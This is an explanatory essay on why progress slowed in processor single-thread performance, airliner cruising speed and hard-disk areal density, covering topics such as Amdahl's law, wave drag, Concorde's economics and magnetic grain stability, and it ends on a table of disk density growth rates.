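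The textbook's 3.5 percent covers a short period in which Intel, then the leading maker of desktop processors, was progressing slowly. AnandTech's *Apple Announces The Apple Silicon M1* compares Intel's chips with Apple's phone chips over the five years to 2020. Intel's best single-thread performance rose 28 percent, or about 5 percent a year, while Apple's nearly tripled, or rose about 24 percent a year. Apple started from a lower level, so part of this was catching up, but its 2020 chip outperformed Intel's best. Notebookcheck's *Apple trounces Intel and AMD in cumulative single-core and IPC gains* reports a tally by a user of X in which the work per cycle of Apple's chips rose 129 percent from 2016 to 2024, or 11 percent a year, far more than at Intel or AMD. Physical limits evidently do not explain all of Intel's slowdown.

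Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) covers a longer period, ending in 2025, and fits a growth rate to the desktop results from each version of the SPEC integer programs. The rate was about 26 percent a year for the 1992 and 1995 versions, 14 percent for the 2000 and 2007 versions, and 10.5 percent for the 2017 version. The early rates are only half the textbook's, but growth fell by more than half in both series.

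By a rough calculation, single-thread performance would have grown 10,000-fold between 2003 and 2025 at 52 percent a year. At the textbook's rates up to 2017 and 10.5 percent a year after that, it would have grown about 20-fold.

### The forecast of 12.5 percent a year

Some researchers had predicted a slowdown while growth was still fast. In *Clock Rate versus IPC*, Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues forecast in 2000 that conventional processors would improve by at most 12.5 percent a year until 2014. They were concerned about wires because shrinking a transistor makes it faster, but a thinner wire has more electrical resistance, so a signal takes longer to travel a given distance along it.

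In one model, as features shrink from 250 to 35 nanometers, the time a signal needs to cross 5 millimeters of a chip's best wiring rises from 170 to 390 picoseconds, while a gate delay falls from 90 to 12.6 picoseconds. Crossing that distance therefore takes about 2 gate delays at 250 nanometers and 31 at 35 nanometers. With a clock cycle of 8 gate delays, a signal on a 35-nanometer chip could reach less than 0.4 percent of the chip's area in one cycle.

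Agarwal and colleagues used these delays to simulate a processor similar to the Alpha 21264 on 18 SPEC programs, at seven feature sizes between 250 and 35 nanometers. They tested a conservative clock cycle of 16 gate delays, an aggressive one of 8, and the still shorter cycles in the industry's roadmap. For each clock, the designer could keep the caches and other on-chip memories at full size and wait more cycles for them, or shrink them to keep the wait at about the same number of cycles. The table shows performance at 35 nanometers relative to a conservative 250-nanometer design from 1997.

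| Clock plan | Frequency (GHz) | Instructions per cycle, full-size memories | Performance gain, full-size memories | Instructions per cycle, smaller memories | Performance gain, smaller memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 gate delays | 5.0 | 1.06 | 6.0 | 1.30 | 7.4 |
| 8 gate delays | 9.9 | 0.63 | 7.2 | 0.63 | 7.2 |
| Industry roadmap | 13.5 | 0.48 | 7.5 | 0.45 | 7.0 |

The clock speeds differ by a factor of nearly three, but performance is almost the same because each gain in frequency brought an almost equal loss in work per cycle. The best result was an increase of about 7.5 times in 17 years, or 12.5 percent a year. If growth had continued at 55 percent a year, performance would have increased 1,720 times over the same period.

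The textbook's growth rates imply that actual performance rose about 90-fold between 1997 and 2014. That is about 12 times the increase Agarwal and colleagues thought possible, and about one-nineteenth of what the old trend would have produced. Most desktop processors in 2014 ran at 4 GHz or less, below the slowest clock in the table, so designers had raised work per cycle far more than the simulations allowed.

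Single-thread performance slowed later than Agarwal and colleagues forecast, mainly because their simulated processor kept the same basic design throughout. They expected research to do somewhat better than their figures, and real designers added more levels of cache and improved the way processors guess and reorder instructions. The model also set no limit on power, which turned out to be what stopped clock speeds from rising. Growth in single-thread performance eventually fell to between 10 and 14 percent a year, close to the forecast, but several years late and only partly for the predicted reason.

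### Itanium and the compiler

Intel and Hewlett-Packard had a substitute that might have kept single-thread performance rising. If it was no longer practical for hardware to find many more independent instructions, a compiler might find them in advance. Their design, called explicitly parallel instruction computing, packed several independent operations into one wide instruction, so the processor could carry them out together without elaborate circuits for finding and reordering them. The companies built the 64-bit Itanium processor line on this principle and expected it to replace Intel's x86 line.

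A compiler must schedule instructions before the program runs, when it often cannot tell how long an instruction will take. Data may arrive from the cache within a few cycles or from main memory after hundreds. Unlike a fixed schedule, an out-of-order processor can respond to the delay when it happens. Branches cause a similar problem because the compiler does not know which way each one will go on a particular run.

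Itanium, a substitute backed by two large companies, reached the market and performed well on scientific programs with regular loops and predictable data. But it did not deliver strong single-thread performance on the ordinary integer programs that most customers ran, and the computer scientist Donald Knuth later remarked that the compilers it needed were basically impossible to write. After delays and disappointing results, customers chose a 64-bit extension of x86, which also ran existing programs. Itanium's approach survives in signal-processing chips, whose programs are small and have simpler branches.

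### Multicore chips and Amdahl's law

Chipmakers settled on putting several processor cores on one chip because this could deliver more performance from the same chip area and power. By Pollack's rule, doubling the size of one core yields about 40 percent more performance, while adding a second core can double the total if the software keeps both busy. As a rough rule, power grows with the cube of frequency, so two cores at 79 percent of the original clock speed use as much power as one core at full speed and can together do 59 percent more work.

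*The revolution inside the box*, a 2008 survey of processor research, adds that small cores are easier to design and test than one large one and need fewer long wires. A manufacturer can also switch off a defective core and sell the chip at a lower price. But the survey calls the move to multiple cores the biggest risk these companies had taken in decades, because it depended on programmers. To benefit fully, a program that ran as four independent threads would need to run as eight after two years and sixteen after four.

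Gene Amdahl had described the basic difficulty in 1967. If a fraction s of a program's work is serial, meaning that only one core can do it, and the rest divides perfectly among N cores, the program speeds up by

Speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

A program that runs for 100 seconds on one core, including 1 second of serial work, takes 2.55 seconds on 64 cores, because the serial part still takes 1 second while the other 99 seconds shrink to 1.55. The speedup is about 39 times, slightly more than the 35 sometimes quoted for this case. If all 64 cores draw power the whole time, nearly 40 percent of the energy does no useful work.

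| Serial share of the work | 4 cores | 64 cores | Unlimited cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9 | 39 | 100 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 25% | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |

A program that is half serial gains little from cores beyond the first few. Real programs usually do worse than Amdahl's law predicts, because threads have to exchange data and wait for one another, and some finish their share of the work early. The law also assumes a problem of fixed size. If someone uses 64 cores to process 64 times as much data, the serial part may hardly grow, and its share of the work would then shrink.

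### Dark silicon

Even a perfectly parallel program needs enough power to run all the cores. After Dennard scaling ended, a chip with a fixed power limit could no longer run all its transistors at full speed at once. Engineers call the part that has to stay off "dark silicon".

Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2013), in *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era*, estimated how much multicore chips could gain in the ten years from 2008, as features shrank from 45 to 8 nanometers. They used measurements of existing Intel and AMD processors to determine how much area and power a core needs for a given single-thread speed, then projected these figures forward. They searched about 800 chip designs for the best one for each of 12 parallel programs. The designs included chips with a few fast cores, chips with many simple cores like those in graphics processors, and chips with a mix of large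 and small cores. All had to fit within a fixed area and a 125-watt power budget.

Doubling performance with each of the five generations would have produced a 32-fold gain. Using the industry roadmap's figures for future transistors, the best designs were projected to average a 7.9-fold gain, or 23 percent a year, with more than half of the chip dark at 8 nanometers. More conservative figures gave a 3.7-fold gain, or 14 percent a year. The roadmap figures assumed that transistors would allow clock frequency to nearly quadruple by the end of the period, while the conservative ones assumed an increase of about a third. Clock frequencies rose far less than fourfold, so the lower projection rests on the more realistic assumption.

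Serial work in the programs limited speedups more than power did. When Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues raised the power budget in their model to as much as 500 watts, eight of the 12 programs still gained no more than tenfold. With the roadmap's transistors, the best chip at 8 nanometers had 442 cores, but a 35-core chip delivered 90 percent of its speedup. Typical desktop software would have gained less, because researchers had chosen these programs for being highly parallel and the model omitted several sources of delay between threads.

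### Which work could move

Multicore chips help most when the work consists of many separate tasks. A web server handles independent requests from thousands of users, and a database can run many queries at once. SPEC (2026) lists a score of 7.64 for one copy of its newest integer test programs on a MacBook Pro with Apple's M5 Pro chip. With 18 copies running at once, one per core, the score is 82.7, or 10.8 times as much. The copies share no work, so Amdahl's law does not limit them. They do share memory, and 12 of the 18 cores are a second type with smaller caches, according to SPEC's description of the machine.

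Other tasks are easy to divide among processors because they repeat the same calculation on many pieces of data. The color of each pixel in an image hardly depends on the others, so graphics processors can work on thousands at a time. Scientific simulations, many parts of video games and the matrix arithmetic in neural networks have a similar structure. Programmers could also benefit without writing parallel code themselves, for example by using a database engine that a specialist had made parallel.

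Older desktop programs were much harder to adapt to parallel chips. *The revolution inside the box* reports a wide consensus that rewriting large sequential programs for many cores was a dead end. Threads can interfere with each other in ways that depend on their exact timing, which makes errors difficult to reproduce and fix. Developers could more easily add a parallel feature, such as speech recognition, to a word processor that otherwise stayed sequential. Some calculations can't be split across cores at all because each step needs the result of the one before.

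The difference still affects buyers in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Apple's 18-core M5 Max beats 96-core Ryzen Threadripper Pro 9995WX in Geekbench* (2026) attributes the result to the benchmark's poor use of large numbers of cores. On such work, a laptop chip with fewer but faster cores can beat a workstation chip. On a server handling thousands of independent requests, the extra cores would matter much more.

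With the move to multicore, manufacturers began to measure performance by the number of tasks a chip completes per second instead of the time one task takes. They could have raised single-thread performance further, but only with more expensive chips. In the 1990s, customers who paid $10,000 or more for a workstation got up to eight times the floating-point speed of a mainstream computer. By the mid-2000s, manufacturers got more total performance for their money by adding another core than by making a core faster.

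## Why airliners stopped getting faster

Airliner cruising speed stalled more than 40 years before processor clock frequency did. Its substitute, the supersonic airliner, got much further than superconducting chips did, carrying paying passengers for 27 years. Ordinary airliners flew no faster during that time, and nobody replaced the supersonic service when it ended.

AVweb's *Is Supersonic Just A Loser?* describes the earlier rise in speed. The Ford Tri-Motor of the 1920s cruised at about twice the speed of the Wright brothers' aircraft, and the Douglas DC-3 doubled that. The last large piston airliners almost doubled it again, and the first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, added nearly 50 percent. The table gives approximate speeds in knots (one knot is 1.15 miles per hour). The figures for the Boeing 707 and for recent airliners come from MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial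 air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, a 2009 explanation by aeronautics professor Mark Drela.

| Airliner | Entered service | Cruising speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Tri-Motor | 1926 | 90 |
| Douglas DC-3 | 1936 | 180 |
| Douglas DC-7 | 1953 | 310 |
| de Havilland Comet | 1952 | 435 |
| Boeing 707 | 1958 | 525 |
| Concorde | 1976 | 1,150 |
| Recent airliners | | 480–510 |

From the Tri-Motor to the 707, airliner speed grew nearly sixfold in 32 years, or 5.7 percent a year. If that rate had continued for another 68 years, airliners would fly at about 22,000 knots in 2026, faster than a satellite in low orbit.

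Airliners may have slowed less since the 707 than the figures suggest. At the altitudes where jets usually cruise, 525 knots is 92 percent of the speed of sound, faster than 707s normally flew, so the figure probably describes a fast cruise at lower altitude. But smaller jets today often cruise at around 450 knots, below the range in the table. Timetables are a worse guide to speed. Slate reported in 2011 that a flight from Washington to Miami took 45 minutes longer than in 1973, but some of the increase came from crowded skies and the extra minutes airlines add to schedules to look punctual. By any of these figures, ordinary cruising speed has stayed flat or fallen slightly for more than 60 years.

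### Drag near the speed of sound

An aircraft's Mach number is its speed divided by the speed of sound in the surrounding air. Sound travels at about 661 knots in air at 15 °C but 574 knots in the cold air above 36,000 feet, so an airliner cruising there at Mach 0.85 flies at 488 knots.

Air speeds up as it passes over the curved top of a wing, so some of it reaches the speed of sound while the aircraft itself is still well below it. As the aircraft accelerates, a pocket of supersonic air forms on the wing. The pocket usually ends in a shock wave, a very thin layer in which the air slows abruptly and its pressure jumps. The shock turns some of the flow's energy into heat. If it is strong enough, the pressure jump also pushes the air nearest the surface away from the wing and leaves a turbulent wake. The resulting extra drag, called wave drag, is close to zero until the shocks form and then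 climbs steeply within a few hundredths of a Mach number.

Designers can postpone the rise in drag by sweeping the wings back, because the shocks depend mainly on the airflow perpendicular to the wing's leading edge. With the 707's sweep of 35 degrees, the speed of that flow is 82 percent of the airspeed, so at Mach 0.85 the wing behaves roughly like a straight wing at Mach 0.70. But a swept wing is longer and heavier for the same span, and it produces less lift at takeoff and landing.

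Engineers later found another way to delay the shocks. In the 1960s Richard Whitcomb of NASA began developing "supercritical" wing sections, which are flatter on top and so accelerate the air less. Manufacturers could have used them to make airliners cruise faster, but mostly used them to build thicker, less swept and therefore lighter wings for the same speed. The Boeing 777's wing is swept only 31.6 degrees.

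### Does drag simply grow with the square of speed?

A common explanation for the stall makes no mention of shock waves. Slate puts it this way: drag is roughly proportional to the square of speed, so flying 10 percent faster takes 21 percent more energy, and flying 40 percent faster about doubles fuel consumption. The formula behind this is

Drag = ½ × ρ × V² × S × C_D

Here ρ is the air density, V is the speed, S is the wing area and C_D is the drag coefficient, which depends on the aircraft's shape, its angle to the airflow and its Mach number. Drag grows with V² only if the other terms stay constant, and in flight they don't. Lift follows the same formula with its own coefficient, and it has to equal the aircraft's weight. A pilot who flies 10 percent faster can climb to where the air is 17 percent thinner, which leaves both lift and drag unchanged as long as the aircraft stays below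 the speed at which wave drag appears.

Even at a fixed altitude, flying 10 percent faster increases drag by less than the 21 percent the rule gives, because part of an aircraft's drag is a by-product of producing lift, and this part falls as speed rises. At the speed where it makes up half of the total, flying 10 percent faster increases drag by only about 2 percent. Airliners cruise somewhat faster than that, so their increase is between 2 and 21 percent.

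The rule that drag rises with the square of speed underestimates drag near Mach 1. By this rule, going from Mach 0.85 to Mach 0.95 should increase drag by 25 percent, but wave drag makes the increase much larger in an airliner designed for Mach 0.85. A 40 percent increase in speed from Mach 0.8 would take the aircraft to Mach 1.12, through the region where the drag coefficient peaks. Well above Mach 1, the coefficient falls again, though it stays higher than in subsonic flight. By the square rule, Concorde at Mach 2 would have had 5.5 times as much drag as an equally heavy airliner at Mach 0.85, but it had about 2.4 times as much.

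Airliners could fly faster with fairly little extra fuel up to about Mach 0.85, but beyond that the fuel required rose sharply. Designers reached this barrier with the first generation of large jets, so speed increases ended within a few years instead of tapering off over decades.

### Engines that work best at lower speeds

A jet engine produces thrust by taking in air and expelling it faster. The thrust equals the mass of air expelled per second times the difference between the exhaust speed and the aircraft's speed. An engine can therefore produce the same thrust with a slower exhaust if it moves more air, and this uses less fuel because it leaves less energy behind in the exhaust.

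Modern engines have a large fan at the front that sends most of the air around the engine's core. In the newest designs of 2009, up to 93 percent of the air bypassed the core, according to the MIT School of Engineering, and the intakes were nearly 10 feet across, more than twice as wide as on older engines.

High-bypass engines lose thrust quickly as the aircraft speeds up. Suppose an airliner flies at 250 meters per second, or about 490 knots. An old engine might expel its exhaust at 600 meters per second, adding 350 to the speed of the air. A high-bypass engine might expel it at 350, adding only 100. If the airliner flies 10 percent faster and the exhaust speeds stay the same, thrust per kilogram of air falls by 7 percent for the old engine and 25 percent for the high-bypass engine. A larger engine could make up the difference, but it would add weight and drag.

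The best speed for an airliner fell slightly as engines improved. Drela adds that a slower aircraft needs less wing sweep, which makes it lighter and cheaper. AVweb estimated in about 2015 that engines and airframes had become a third more efficient since 1970 at about the same speed. Progress was now measured in fuel per passenger instead of knots, and the two measures conflicted.

### The range equation for a 747 and for Concorde

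In steady flight, thrust equals drag, and drag equals the aircraft's weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio, L/D. As the aircraft burns fuel, it gets lighter and needs less thrust. Adding up the fuel over a whole flight gives the Breguet range equation, named after the French aircraft builder Louis Breguet:

Range = (V / c) × (L/D) × ln(W_start / W_end)

V is the speed, c is the weight of fuel burned per hour for each unit of thrust, and ln is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the aircraft's weight at the start of the cruise to its weight at the end. The table uses rounded figures for a Boeing 747 and for Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner.

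| | Boeing 747 | Concorde |
|---|---|---|
| Mach number | 0.85 | 2.0 |
| Speed, V (knots) | 488 | 1,147 |
| Fuel per hour per unit of thrust, c | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Lift-to-drag ratio, L/D | 17 | 7.1 |
| (V / c) × (L/D), in nautical miles | 13,800 | 6,800 |
| Share of starting weight burned in 3,000 nautical miles | 20% | 36% |

For the same thrust, Concorde's engines burned twice as much fuel per hour as the 747's, but the aircraft flew 2.35 times as far in that hour. Its engines therefore used about 15 percent less fuel per mile for the same thrust. However, Concorde needed 2.4 times as much thrust for each ton of weight, because its short, slender wing kept wave drag down at Mach 2 but produced lift inefficiently.

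Concorde compared even less well per seat because its cabin was small. On the New York to London route, about 3,000 nautical miles, a Concorde starting at 185 metric tons with 100 seats would burn 66 tons of fuel by this formula, or 0.66 tons per seat. A 747 starting at 300 tons with 400 seats would burn 58 tons, or about 0.15 tons per seat. Both aircraft actually burned more, because the formula leaves out takeoff and climb, but it is about right that Concorde burned four to five times as much per seat.

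### Concorde on the market

Concorde flew scheduled services from 1976 to 2003, mainly across the Atlantic, and took about three and a half hours from New York to London instead of seven. By AVweb's count, only 14 entered service, all with British Airways and Air France, and nine were still flying at the end. The two airlines reportedly broke even or made a profit on those flights, but the British and French governments had paid to develop the aircraft. A Soviet rival, the Tupolev Tu-144, made 55 passenger flights, in 1977 and 1978.

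Near the end of Concorde's service, a round trip cost between $10,000 and $12,000, according to AVweb. Boom Supersonic's *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* gives $20,000 in 2016 dollars, about a quarter more than AVweb's upper figure after adjusting for inflation. Boom is developing a rival airliner, so it has an interest in making Concorde look expensive.

The United States had planned a larger supersonic airliner, the Boeing 2707, which was to carry 200 to 300 passengers at up to Mach 3, with the government paying most of the cost. Air brought to rest against an aircraft's nose reaches nearly 120 °C at Mach 2 and more than 300 °C at Mach 3, so Boeing would have had to build largely in titanium, while Concorde's builders could still use aluminum. The government at one point predicted sales of up to 500 supersonic airliners by 1990, but Congress cut off the money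 in 1971.

Supersonic airliners never got past the slow early part of their S-curve. Concorde's makers designed an improved version with better wings and quieter, more economical engines, but dropped it because hardly anyone was buying the first version. The 747 and its successors had enough customers to pay for several generations of engine improvements.

### The ban on supersonic flight over land

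A supersonic aircraft creates shock waves along its whole length. On the way down they merge into two, one from the nose and one from the tail, and people along the entire route hear a sonic boom. In 1964 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, had military jets fly supersonic over Oklahoma City several times a day for six months. About a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms.

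In 1973, the FAA banned civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 over the United States without special permission, and many other countries imposed their own bans. Drela calls the sonic boom "pretty much a show-stopper" for supersonic airliners.

Boom Supersonic argues that the US banned supersonic flight over land to protect American manufacturers from Concorde, since a regulator worried about noise would have limited noise instead of speed. But FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) attributes the form of the rule to technical limits in 1973, when researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom and the technology to monitor and control booms was too limited to enforce one. In 1978 the agency extended the rule to aircraft over the sea whose booms reached the coast, which fits a concern about noise. It had also first proposed the ban in 1970, while the US government was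 still funding an American supersonic airliner.

### Boeing's Sonic Cruiser

Airlines could also have bought faster subsonic aircraft, which the ban did not cover. In 1961 the American manufacturer Convair introduced a jet that could reach Mach 0.91. Fuel was cheap, but Slate reports that few airlines would give up fuel efficiency for speed, and Convair built only 37 of the jets.

Boeing tried again in 2001 with the Sonic Cruiser, an airliner with a slender body and a large swept wing, designed to cruise at Mach 0.95 to 0.98. It would have saved 40 to 50 minutes on an Atlantic crossing. Boeing expected it to burn about as much fuel per passenger as the 767, an airliner from the early 1980s, because lighter materials and better engines would make up for the extra drag.

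The Sonic Cruiser's materials and engines promised to cut fuel use by about 20 percent if used in an aircraft of ordinary shape and speed. Airlines that had lost much of their business after the attacks of September 2001 preferred the fuel savings to higher speed. Boeing canceled the Sonic Cruiser in December 2002 and developed the design that became the 787, which cruises at Mach 0.85.

This episode is better evidence of what airlines wanted than Concorde's failure is, because the two designs used the same technology, came from the same manufacturer, and would not have made a sonic boom. The crisis after 2001 complicates that evidence, but Convair's customers had made the same choice 40 years earlier, in a growing market.

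### What an hour was worth

Suppose a traveler in 2003 paid $11,000 for a round trip on Concorde and saved seven hours in total. Each hour saved cost about $710 compared with a $6,000 business-class ticket on an ordinary airliner, or about $1,470 compared with a $700 economy ticket. The two ordinary fares are assumptions, but any plausible fares would put the cost per hour far above average pay in the United States, which was then about $17 an hour. Someone whose time was worth $1,470 an hour would earn nearly $3 million in a normal working year.

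Fuel accounted for little of the gap between Concorde and 747 fares. Concorde burned about half a ton more fuel per seat than a 747 on each crossing, according to the range equation. At the 2003 jet fuel price of roughly $280 a ton, the extra fuel cost less than $300 per round trip, or about $40 for each hour saved. A business traveler would have paid that. Most of the remaining gap came from maintaining a tiny, aging fleet, from flying with few seats, and from airlines charging as much as passengers would pay.

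For an economy passenger, however, even $300 would have raised the price of a $700 ticket by more than 40 percent. A supersonic airliner built in large numbers would have been much cheaper to run than Concorde, but it would still have needed more fuel, more thrust and more expensive materials per seat than a subsonic one. Faster travel was therefore a product for a minority of passengers, and people planning supersonic airliners have always disagreed about how large that minority is.

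The order of events helps separate the causes. Congress stopped funding the 2707 in March 1971. Pan Am and TWA, the most important potential customers for Concorde, gave up their options to buy it in January 1973. The US ban on supersonic flight over land took effect that April, and the oil crisis began in October. Expensive oil cannot explain the earlier decisions, although it ended any chance of a recovery. The ban could still have influenced the airlines, which had seen it coming since the FAA proposed it three years earlier. But it still allowed supersonic flights over the Atlantic, and even there only the national airlines of Britain and France, the countries that built Concorde, ever bought it.

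Physics made the next step in speed, to supersonic flight, large and expensive, and airlines didn't take it because most passengers wouldn't pay for it. Regulation and fuel prices shrank an already small market. If sonic booms had been harmless, domestic routes might have supported a fleet big enough to bring costs down, and we can't rule that out from the history of the 14 Concordes that airlines flew.

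Passengers may have gained from the switch to efficiency even if fares did not fall. AVweb's columnist gives only one example, a discounted round trip from New York to Europe that he remembers costing $199 in 1971, or about $1,168 in 2014 dollars, slightly less than a ticket cost in 2014. But jet fuel had become about four times as expensive after inflation, and more efficient aircraft helped keep passengers from bearing the full increase.

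### The absolute airspeed record

The official record for the fastest aircraft is a separate metric, because the aircraft that set it did not have to be profitable. A piston-engined Messerschmitt reached 755 km/h in 1939, and a Gloster Meteor with turbojets reached 975 km/h in 1945. A Fairey Delta 2 reached 1,822 km/h in 1956 with the help of afterburners, which inject extra fuel into a jet's exhaust. Lockheed's YF-12 reached 3,331 km/h in 1965, and its close relative the SR-71, an American spy plane, reached 3,530 km/h in July 1976. The record more than quadrupled in the 26 years to 1965, rose 6 percent in the next 11, and has not been broken in the 50 years since.

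The SR-71's engines were turbojets with afterburners, although Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay attributes this record to ramjets that had reached their limit. A ramjet has no compressor and relies on its forward motion to compress the incoming air. At high speed, the SR-71's intake did much of the compression, and large ducts carried some of the air past the core directly into the afterburner, so the engine worked partly like a ramjet while the turbojet at its center kept running.

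Ramjets had not reached their limit either. Lockheed's unmanned X-7 test vehicle exceeded Mach 4 on ramjet power in the 1950s. Heat did more to limit the SR-71's top speed, since at Mach 3.2 the air reached its compressors at nearly 390 °C, not far below the permitted maximum of 427 °C.

Faster aircraft existed before the record was set. The X-15, a rocket plane, flew at 7,274 km/h in 1967, but it did not qualify because a bomber carried it into the air. Alexander's other explanation, that nobody had enough reason to pay for the next step, is much more convincing. By the 1970s, satellites could photograph the ground without risking a pilot, and missiles could deliver warheads faster than any bomber.

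### The attempt to bring supersonic travel back

Boom Supersonic plans to sell an airliner called Overture. It claims that modern engines, aerodynamics and carbon-fiber materials make a small supersonic airliner profitable at business-class fares, and that there is a market for more than 1,000 of them even without flights over land. That would be about 70 times the number of Concordes that entered service. *Trump Administration Seeks To End 50-Year Ban on Supersonic Flights Over America* (Funk, 2026) repeats the claim that Overture will fly from New York to London in 3 hours and 40 minutes, slightly slower than Concorde. Public money is again involved, though far less of it. Boom is eligible for at least $116 million in state and local incentives (AviationPros, *Boom Supersonic friendly US Senate bill advances to floor debate*).

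The legal obstacle may soon shrink. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* gives the deadline as December 3, 2025, but the agency published its proposal only in July 2026. The House of Representatives had passed a bill with the same aim in March, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July. The FAA's rule was not yet final when the comment period closed in August.

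The proposal would replace the speed limit with a limit on noise. A sonic boom could raise the air pressure at the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde. Pilots can already meet this limit with a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air at low altitude than in the cold air above, so the shock waves bend back upward before they reach the ground. People on the ground hear only a low rumble, which NASA compared to background street noise. Boom Supersonic demonstrated the technique with a small test aircraft in February 2025.

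Mach cutoff works only if the aircraft's speed over the ground stays below the speed of sound at the surface. In still air on a standard day, that is 661 knots, or about Mach 1.15 at cruising altitude. An airliner at that speed would be 35 percent faster than one at Mach 0.85 and would save about 70 minutes between New York and Los Angeles. Concorde, by comparison, more than doubled the speed of its rivals. The airliner would also cruise close to the Mach number at which the drag coefficient is highest, and its pilots would need accurate forecasts of wind and temperature along the whole route.

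Flying much faster over land requires an aircraft that makes a quieter boom. NASA's X-59, a research aircraft built by Lockheed Martin, has a long, thin shape designed to keep its shock waves from merging. It first flew in October 2025 and broke the sound barrier on June 5, 2026 (Hatfield, *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time*, 2026). A week later it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, the conditions NASA had chosen for its noise tests (Aviation Week, *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’*, 2026). By late October it had made 41 flights and reached Mach 1.53.

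*NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) reports that NASA is preparing to measure the X-59's sound. NASA will then fly the aircraft over several American communities and ask residents what they heard. Until regulators have those answers, the FAA does not intend to allow any boom above 0.11 pounds per square foot, even from a low-boom design. The FAA must also still set takeoff and landing noise limits for supersonic aircraft, and the International Civil Aviation Organization does not expect to finish a global standard for low-boom flight before 2031.

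## Why hard-disk density slowed for more than a decade

Buyers of hard disks never stopped wanting higher areal density, whereas airlines mostly chose not to buy the faster aircraft available to them. Fitting more bits on each disk is the main way to make storage cheaper, and DSHR (2013), a blog on long-term data storage, attributes about three quarters of the fall in price per gigabyte to rising density. Yet density growth fell from about 40 percent a year to single digits around 2010. Disk makers had a substitute, heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), which worked in the laboratory but did not go into volume production until 2024.

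### How heat erases small magnetic grains

A hard disk drive contains one or more spinning disks with a thin magnetic film on each side. The film consists of tiny crystals, called grains, and each grain is a permanent magnet that can point in either of two opposite directions. To store a bit, the write head applies a magnetic field that sets the direction of a small patch of grains.

*Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era* (Trantham, 2026) reports that the patch storing one bit measures 803 by 80 nanometers at 10 gigabits per square inch (Gb/in²), a density typical of drives in about 2000. At 1 terabit per square inch (Tb/in²), a hundred times as dense, the patch measures 51 by 13 nanometers. *Hot time for hard disks* (McKenzie, 2020) reports that by 2020 a bit was only six to eight grains wide and two or three grains long.

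A grain keeps its direction because turning it around takes energy. The height of this energy barrier is K × V, where V is the grain's volume and K, the anisotropy, measures how strongly the material resists being turned. Heat jostles the grain constantly and now and then carries it over the barrier, just as heat carries electrons through a transistor that is switched off. The average time before this happens is

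τ = τ₀ × e^(KV/kT)

T is the absolute temperature, kT is the thermal energy, and τ₀ is about a nanosecond. The table shows how quickly the time falls as the grain shrinks.

| KV/kT | Length, width and height relative to the first row | Average time before the grain flips |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 3.6 billion years |
| 40 | 0.87 | about 7 years |
| 30 | 0.79 | 3 hours |
| 20 | 0.69 | half a second |

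Shrinking a magnetic grain by 21 percent in each dimension can cut the time it keeps its data from billions of years to hours.

A ratio of 40 may not be enough for a drive that has to last five years, because grains vary in size, the smallest flip first, and the magnetic fields of neighboring bits lower the barrier. In recording experiments, Weller and Doerner saw decay begin at a ratio of about 35, and they estimated that ten years of storage at 40 Gb/in² would require a ratio of about 60. Slides from the disk maker HGST (2014) give 40 to 60 as the working range.

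### The three-way conflict

Engineers could protect small grains from heat by choosing a material with higher magnetic anisotropy (K), but this also makes the grains harder for the write head to magnetize. They call this conflict between small grain size, thermal stability and writability the recording trilemma.

Grains lie at random, so the edges of each bit are ragged, which adds noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is roughly proportional to the number of grains in the bit, so engineers have to shrink the grains to make a bit smaller without losing signal quality. Halving every dimension quadruples the density but cuts the volume of each grain to an eighth. KV/kT, the ratio of the grain's magnetic energy barrier to its thermal energy, then drops from 60 to 7.5, and the grain's magnetization flips within about two microseconds.

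To keep KV at 60 kT, K has to rise as V falls. The field that turns a grain is roughly 2K/M, where M is the grain's magnetization, and the write head has to supply at least that much. If B is the strongest field the head can produce, K can be no larger than MB/2. Combining the two conditions gives a minimum volume:

V ≥ 120 kT / (M × B)

None of these quantities can be improved much. A drive has to work at room temperature or above. Grains with a higher M disturb their neighbors more. The strongest known head materials saturate at about 2.4 tesla, and smaller bits need smaller heads, which generally produce weaker fields, as Western Digital's *The HAMR Future* explains.

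In 2000, Thompson and Best of IBM predicted in *The future of magnetic data storage technology* that density growth would run into trouble within five years and fundamental problems within ten. They expected simple shrinking to fail at about 40 Gb/in², adjustments to the existing method to reach 100 to 200, and a change to perpendicular recording to add a factor of two to four. That put the limit at no more than 800 Gb/in², and the industry reached somewhat over 1,100 before growth stopped. They knew that earlier forecasts had failed badly. Engineers had predicted limits of 2, 7 and 130 megabits per square inch, and the best drives in 2000 stored nearly a hundred times the highest of these.

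### Growth before and after 2010

IBM's first disk drive, in 1956, stored 2,000 bits per square inch. The table combines growth rates from the Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit/sq. in* and its later page, *Heat assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) finally arrives*. The last row uses 8 percent to represent "single digits".

| Period | Growth per year | Increase over ten years at that rate |
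|---|---|---|
| 1956–1971 | 50% | 58-fold |
| Next 20 years | 25% | 9-fold |
| From 1991 | 60% | 110-fold |
| Average, 1957–2015 | 41% | 31-fold |
| From about 2010 | 8% | 2.2-fold |

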